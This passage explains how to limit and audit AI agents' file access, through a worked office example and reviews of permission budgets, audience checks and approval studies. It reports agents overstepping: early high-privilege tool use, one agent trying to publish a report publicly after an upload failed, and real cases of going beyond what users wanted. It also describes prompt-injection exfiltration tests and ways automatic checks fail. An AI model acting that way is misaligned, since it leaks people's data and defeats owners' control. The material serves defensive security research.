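Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose letting an agent's permissions grow and shrink as it works. The agent starts with a small baseline, and the owner sets an outer limit, called the envelope, on what it may request. Extra permissions are leases that expire, and holding one uses up a budget that refills slowly. An independent program issues and withdraws the permissions, so the agent can't keep them by refusing to cooperate. The agent can see in advance how much of the budget each option would use, and it can return a permission early to stop drawing on the budget.

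More powerful permissions cost more. In the paper's illustration, reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administering 9. The cost also rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination:

$$\text{cost per minute} = \frac{1}{1-\varphi}\sum_g h_g w_g$$

Here *w* is the weight of each extra permission, *h* is a factor of at least 1 that grows with repeated requests, and φ is the fraction of a forbidden combination that is already present. The example forbids an agent from having all three of untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send information out in one session. The multiplier is 1.5 when one of the three is present and 3 when two are, and the system refuses the third. Giving back a permission doesn't reset this, because the agent may retain what it read.

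In a simulated task, the agent has to fix broken software. It reads the code for six minutes at 1.5 units a minute, then gets permission to change the code as well and works for six minutes at 14 units a minute. The total is 9 + 84 = 93 units. Asking for both permissions at the start and keeping them for 20 minutes would have brought the total to 240.

In a second simulation, hidden instructions tell the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent gets access to eight private repositories before the budget stops it, and the ban on the forbidden combination prevents it from publishing anything. Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers as illustrations and caution against treating the simulation as an empirical result.

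This would protect Ana less well from an accident than from that attack. If her agent reads Ben's spreadsheet and writes to "For client", it has sensitive data and a way to send information out, but perhaps no untrusted input, so the combination is allowed. With one permission to read and one to write, the agent would use about 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. A five-minute job would use 60 units of the example's 600-unit budget, and Carol would learn the salary.

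The company could forbid an agent from both reading sensitive data and writing where outsiders can read, but then somebody has to label the spreadsheet as sensitive. Labelling all of Northwind as sensitive would stop the agent from writing client summaries at all. The proposal acknowledges that the labels are critical, and that a budget limits how long an agent has access but not the harm it can do in a few seconds. It recommends a ban, or approval for each use, when a mistake can't be undone.

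How much each lease covers also matters. If a lease covers a whole folder, a lease on Northwind also gives the agent access to the spreadsheet, as the editor role did. If each lease covers only one file, the agent may have to request dozens of them to write one summary.

### Does showing the cost change what agents do?

The proposal depends partly on agents considering the costs they see. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested this on eight models with ToolPrivBench. In some runs, they added a note to each tool's description with its type (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. In others, they instructed the agent to use the least powerful tool and to retry after errors, either with or without the notes. The agent could ignore both the notes and the instruction.

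They also recorded how often the agent finished the task without ever using a high-privilege tool. These are the results for six of the models, with neither form of help and with both:

| Model | Used a high-privilege tool too early: neither | Both | Finished without one: neither | Both |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 16.2% | 6.4% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 2.9% | 18.8% | 51.1% |
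| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 0.9% | 3.9% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 1.7% | 5.5% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 11.9% | 20.0% |

The notes alone often only delayed the use of high-privilege tools. For Qwen3.5-397B, they cut early use by 19.3 percentage points, but the rate of use after all three ordinary tools had failed once rose by 15.1 points. In one scenario, the model tried each ordinary tool, got three errors and then used the high-privilege one. When it was also given the instruction, it retried the first ordinary tool, which worked.

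The instruction probably did better because it told the agent to retry, and retrying always succeeds in this benchmark, whereas real errors sometimes persist. With GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, agents finished more tasks without a high-privilege tool when given the instruction alone than when given the combination.

The agents seem to respond to the privilege information itself. When the researchers replaced it with each tool's typical response time, early use of high-privilege tools didn't fall significantly for any model, and for DeepSeek-v3.2 it rose by 12.1 points. The privilege values don't need to be exact, since most of the benefit remained on the two models where the researchers replaced 30% of them with random values.

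Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a low completion rate because it usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, which the benchmark counts as an unfinished task. It often added that it had chosen not to use the more powerful tools. Ben would probably prefer this behavior to an agent that searches the whole Drive, but Ana would have no summary on Friday.

Connector developers could try the same notes with little effort, for example by marking one tool as reading a single folder and another as searching everything the user can open. Parkinson and colleagues treat such notes as an addition to enforced limits, because even with both kinds of help, Qwen3.5-397B still used a high-privilege tool at some point in 39.3% of scenarios. Their experiment didn't include the enforced budget from the elastic proposal, so it doesn't show whether a budget would have prevented those cases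 or left more tasks unfinished.

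## Checking what the agent writes and who can read it

Narrower grants don't help when a job needs Ben's spreadsheet. Whether Carol learns the salaries then depends on where the agent puts its answer and who has access to that location.

### Comparing readers before a write

The formula for newly exposed readers can work as a routine check. Whenever the agent is about to create, edit, copy, move or comment on a file, the connector would take these steps:

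1. List every file the agent has opened for the task, and work out who can open all of them.
2. Look up who can open the destination, counting inherited entries, groups and links.
3. Allow the write if everyone who can open the destination can also open all the sources.
4. Otherwise, save the text where only Ana can read it, or ask her first, naming the sources and the new readers.

After reading the meeting notes, the budget and the salaries, the agent could still save its weekly notes in the main Northwind folder, because only Ana and Ben can open it. It couldn't save a summary in "For client", which anyone with the link can open.

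The check is too broad to use as it is. Carol can't open the meeting notes or the schedule either, so the check would also stop a summary that only gave the date of the next draft, and Ana would have to answer the same question every Friday. A practical version needs a way to let suitable information through.

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs such a check between an agent and its tools. Each piece of data carries the set of people who may read it, and when the agent combines data, the result keeps only the readers common to all of it. The system compares that set with the recipients before each tool call. It also takes into account the data the call itself will read, so it can stop a single tool that opens a confidential ledger and emails it out.

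Once the agent has read the salaries, the set of people who can read its output shrinks to Ana and Ben and can't grow again, so even a meeting reminder could go only to them. A person or a rule can allow an exception for one exact call, or a program can strip out the sensitive parts. The agent can also open the spreadsheet in a temporary branch that passes back only a tightly limited answer, such as yes or no to "Did staff costs rise?", but someone must decide beforehand that Carol may see answers like that.

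In repeated runs of 20 simulated office tasks, three models finished 88% to 90% of runs with the system on, and no planted attack succeeded in 600 runs. With its protections left open, the models finished 90% to 92.5% of runs, but 30% to 39.5% of the attacks worked. Removing the temporary branches cut one model's completion rate from 88% to 56.5%. On a second benchmark, completion was lower, at 64.2% to 76.7%. All of these attacks were deliberate, so the tests are weaker evidence about whether the system would stop an agent from including a salary by mistake.

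FlowSeal, the defence in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026), checks content as well as readers. It intercepts every write and share call, and a separate model that never receives the agent's conversation compares the outgoing text with the protected records. This could let the delivery date through and stop the salary. In tests where people tried to persuade the agent to disclose protected items, 0% to 3.3% of the items leaked. The agent finished 72.4% of ordinary tasks with FlowSeal, against 75.9% with the best of the other defences. The comparing model can still make mistakes, and FlowSeal needs a record that Ben's spreadsheet is protected, which nobody at Northwind has made.

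### Where the check fails

If a folder is shared with a group, the connector needs permission to look up the group's members. The group may contain other groups, or people from Carol's company whose names Ana's service can't list. APPA lets a company connect a staff directory for this lookup, and blocks the write if it can't determine who the readers are. Blocking is the safe choice, but a team that shares everything with groups would have many writes blocked until somebody connected the directory.

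The connector also has to treat "anyone with the link" as everybody, so the summary would fail the check even if only Carol had the link. If Ana replaced the link with a permission entry for Carol, the question to Ana could at least name Carol as the new reader.

The check's result can also go out of date. Suppose Ana opens the main folder to the client in May. Carol could then read every set of weekly notes since January, although each one passed the check when the agent saved it. Kravchenko and colleagues' model does not cover access lists that somebody widens later. Running the check again whenever a folder's sharing changes would catch this, but the agent isn't writing anything at that point, so the file service or an administrator's script would have to run it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes similar cases. Somebody can withdraw approval for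 a message while it waits in a queue, and an agent can keep a stored result after it loses access to the source.

The check can also miss facts the agent saved in an earlier session. Suppose the agent reads the salaries on Monday, stores a note that the new analyst earns £68,000, and writes the client summary in a new session on Friday. It didn't open the spreadsheet on Friday, so the check has nothing to compare the summary against. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) proposes storing each remembered fact with the audience present when the agent recorded it, and using the fact only if every current viewer belonged to that audience. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) has a similar rule for destinations, which lets a remembered item go only where every viewer is in the item's audience. Under either rule, a fact from Monday's conversation with Ana couldn't go into a summary for Carol.

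Finally, the check relies on the sources' permissions being correct. If Ben had saved his spreadsheet in a folder that the whole company could open, the agent could post the salaries on a company-wide page and still pass the check.

### Mandatory access control for agents

Under mandatory access control, central rules decide what is allowed, and a file's owner can't override them by sharing the file. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply this to agents with a system called SEAgent. It records each task as a graph whose arrows show information moving between the user, agents, tools and databases. Before each tool call, it looks for a rule that matches the path so far, then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user. If no rule matches, the call goes ahead. One rule blocks the email tool if the agent has already used a tool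 that returns highly sensitive personal data.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of planted instructions, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. In ordinary tasks, SEAgent raised no false alarms when the agent needed one or two tools. When it needed three or more, the false alarm rate was 5.13%, or two cases, both because the researchers had labelled Wikipedia as unfiltered. SEAgent's accuracy was fairly close to the unprotected agent's, at 74.7% compared with 70.3% on one-tool tasks and 71.3% compared with 79.3% on two-tool tasks.

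Ana's problem is different, because Ji and colleagues assume that agents overstep only when an attacker prompts them to. SEAgent also labels whole tools, agents and databases. The agent reads both the schedule and the salaries with read_file_content, so they get the same label. If an administrator marks that tool as highly sensitive, the email rule blocks the schedule too; otherwise, it lets the salaries through. A rule can match the text that a tool receives, so it could name Ben's spreadsheet, but only after somebody had noticed the file.

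When SEAgent retrieves information from an earlier task, it also restores the record of where that information came from, so the source isn't forgotten.

When SEAgent asks the user about a call, one option is "Always allow this pattern", which creates a permanent exception for that path from one tool to another. If Ana chose it for a harmless Friday summary, the exception might also cover a summary that includes salaries, since both would follow the same path.

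### Asking a person

Parkinson and colleagues cite a figure that users approve 93% of permission requests. It comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the company's coding agent, which gives no sample size or dates for the figure. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the rate at 97%.

Anthropic's experiment is better evidence of carelessness than a high approval rate, because most requests are for routine commands that should be approved. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and, partway through, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The overall refusal rate is very low, even considering that the testers may have cared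 less than usual because they weren't working on their own projects, and that Anthropic was arguing for replacing approval requests with an automatic check.

If a company's agents ask for approval of 100 client-facing writes a week and six of them disclose something they shouldn't, reviewers who catch 13.6% of those disclosures would stop fewer than one a week on average. In Okta's *AI agents are the new insider threat*, Instacart's security chief says such requests eventually lead users to tell the agent to stop asking and just do what's helpful.

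People look more closely at some questions than others. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, though they may often have done so for reasons unrelated to safety. Ana would probably do better with one question about the finished summary than with ten about individual files. She would also be more likely to stop if the prompt read "This summary uses Ben's salary spreadsheet, and anyone with the link will be able to read it" than if it read "Save to For client?"

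Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. It did less well on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, missing about nine (17%). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. An instruction such as "Send Carol the summary" could cause the same mistake, since it sounds like consent to share whatever the summary contains.

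The check now also looks up whether the destination of a git push, which uploads code to a repository, is public, private or trusted. This is close to an audience check for code and might have prevented some of the PixelLeak uploads. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead, but the check blocked it. But according to the engineering post, Claude can write files inside the project folder without going through the check. If "For client" were a synced folder inside that project, a summary could reach Carol without any review.

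### Settings that need no judgement each time

With the simplest setting, the agent saves everything to a private folder, such as "Agent writes", by default. Ana then reads one document a week instead of answering repeated requests, but she could get into the habit of moving each one to "For client" without reading it.

An administrator can also turn off public links on the drives that agents use. Files there can't inherit an "anyone" entry, so the audience check can check names and groups. This would mostly inconvenience Carol, who would need an account. Ana might also avoid the rule by putting the drafts in a personal folder that the company doesn't control, which would be worse.

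Where public links stay on, an expiration date limits how long a mistake lasts. SharePoint administrators can make these links expire after a set number of days. Drive's links can't expire, but Ana could replace hers with access for Carol that ends on a set date.

### Finding mistakes afterwards

A report on what the agent has written is useful only if it shows effective access. In this invented example, nobody has set any sharing on the files themselves, so a report with only the second column would make them all look equally private:

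| File the agent wrote | Sharing set on the file | People who can open it | Sources with fewer readers |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Weekly notes | None | Ana and Ben | None |
| Client timetable | None | Anyone with the link | Schedule |
| Client summary | None | Anyone with the link | Notes, budget, salary spreadsheet |

Someone then has to read the report. If mistakes are equally likely on any day, each one stays in place for an average of about 45 days with a quarterly review, and three or four days with a weekly one. A weekly review is realistic only if the report is short, so it should probably list only new cases since the last review where more people can read a file than can read its sources.

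Permissions need reviewing as well as files. Larry Kovalsky of the security company Netskope argues that an inventory made on the day an agent starts work is almost worthless three months later, because the agent gains access through each system people connect it to. In a Netskope-sponsored survey of 275 US federal IT and security leaders, 24% reported high or complete visibility into AI that acts through programming interfaces. The leaders were judging their own visibility, so the real share might be lower.

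Many agents also keep their access after people stop using them. Arrakis Security examined thousands of agents in its customers' systems over 12 weeks. According to Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*, about 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180. About a quarter of these dormant agents would start in response to an unsigned request from outside the organisation. Arrakis sells security for agents, and its customers may not be typical. Some of the agents idle for 60 days may have been scheduled to run only once a quarter.

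Another vendor, Token Security, similarly reports in Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy* (2026) that 65.4% of the agentic chatbots it examined had never been used but still had working credentials.

The obvious remedy is to end any grant that an agent hasn't used for a set time. A 60-day limit would cut off an agent that writes a quarterly report, while a 180-day limit would, by Arrakis's figures, miss about 32% of enabled agents, some of which nobody needs. About 100 days seems a sensible compromise. An owner who wrongly loses a grant has to ask for it again, which is annoying but makes somebody reconsider it. Access granted for a project has a more natural end date, so if Ana's agent has its own account, she should be able to set its access to expire when Northwind finishes.

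### What CISA, the NSA and their partners recommend

The main official advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the NSA, and agencies in Canada, New Zealand and the UK. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May.

The six agencies tell organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data, and to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, that advice rules out Ana's arrangement once Ben saves his spreadsheet, even though writing a weekly summary is among the lowest-risk office tasks. One of the agencies' example scenarios describes a similar problem. A company gives a purchasing agent wide access to reduce friction and evaluates its permissions only at setup. In the agencies' scenario, an attacker then exploits this.

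Several recommendations apply to the audience check. System designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when the agent needs human approval. When the situation is uncertain, the agent should stop and refer the matter to a person, which would cover cases where the connector can't list a group's members. Organisations should log permission changes and the information the agent retrieved, and agents shouldn't be able to write to the logs. These logs would give the check a list of sources that doesn't depend on the model's memory.

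The agencies recommend keeping a registry of agents and their authorised roles, and regularly comparing it with the agents that are actually running. Kovalsky overstates this guidance by describing knowledge of what an agent can reach as "a named federal security requirement" under it. The document is only advice, and such a registry wouldn't show Ana that the agent can open Ben's file.

### If the salary gets out

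Suppose Ben opens "For client" and finds the analyst's salary in the latest summary. Ana could respond in this order:

1. **Cut the access.** She saves the address and a screenshot of the sharing settings, then closes the link and pauses the agent. If she only deletes the summary, the agent might put the figure in next Friday's, particularly if it uses an old summary as a template.
2. **Replace any exposed credentials.** If the summary also included a password or an access key, she changes it before working out who saw it, because a stranger could be using it already.
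3. **Find the copies.** The agent's log should show when it first opened the spreadsheet. Ana then checks everything the agent wrote after that, including comments, messages and anything in its memory. The figure may also survive in older versions of a document, or in the index of another connector.
4. **Clear the search results.** She asks each search engine that lists the folder to remove it.
5. **Check who opened the file.** Access logs can name people who signed in, but not visitors who used the public link without signing in. An empty list of names therefore doesn't show that nobody read it.

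She should also tell the analyst, who had no part in any of this and may hear about it from Carol.

### Limits on reach or detection?

Security specialists disagree about whether to focus mainly on limiting what agents can open or on noticing what they do. Michael Bargury of Zenity, who made the Whac-a-Mole comparison, favours detection. Ben's spreadsheet illustrates Bargury's point, because a colleague can undo careful permissions just by saving a file. Wise, also writing for Zenity, adds in *What Least Privilege Really Means for AI Agents* that an agent's needs change at each step, so permissions that were correct at the start are often wrong two actions later.

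Others want to limit the agent's access first. In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* (2026), Michael Scott of Immuta argues that companies should treat an agent as a less trusted identity than the person using it, without access to everything that person can open. He also asks whether its permissions end when the work is finished. Microsoft (2026) warns that an agent without its own identity and narrowly defined roles can reach data beyond what people intended. IT Brew's *Synthetic identities are the next step for security in an agentic age* (2026) quotes an executive at Palo Alto Networks who recommends "zero standing privileges", meaning no permanent permissions. It also quotes Marshall Heilman of DTEX, who says that people reading through alerts are too far behind an agent to prevent damage.

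Most of these people work for companies that sell one of the solutions, and the companies disagree less than their slogans suggest. Zenity's co-founder emphasises detection, but the company also calls least privilege "foundational". In July 2026, it began selling checks that can block an agent's action before it happens, according to Help Net Security's *Zenity advances AI governance with Runtime Boundaries* (2026). These checks restrict what agents do more than what they can access.

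The disagreement is about how much a company can know in advance. For the weekly summary, Ana knows which three files the agent needs, so she can limit its access to those, and the agent can't expose a spreadsheet it has never opened. Detection is much weaker here. If Carol reads the summary ten minutes after the agent saves it, an alert a minute later comes too late to stop her.

Detection matters more when a mistake would otherwise last. In the PixelLeak case, the utility's billing records stayed public until an outside firm called, and an alert on new public repositories could have ended that exposure within hours. Strict access limits would defeat the purpose of an assistant that has to search all 12,000 files Ana can open, so protection has to come mostly from a check before each write and a quick alert afterwards.
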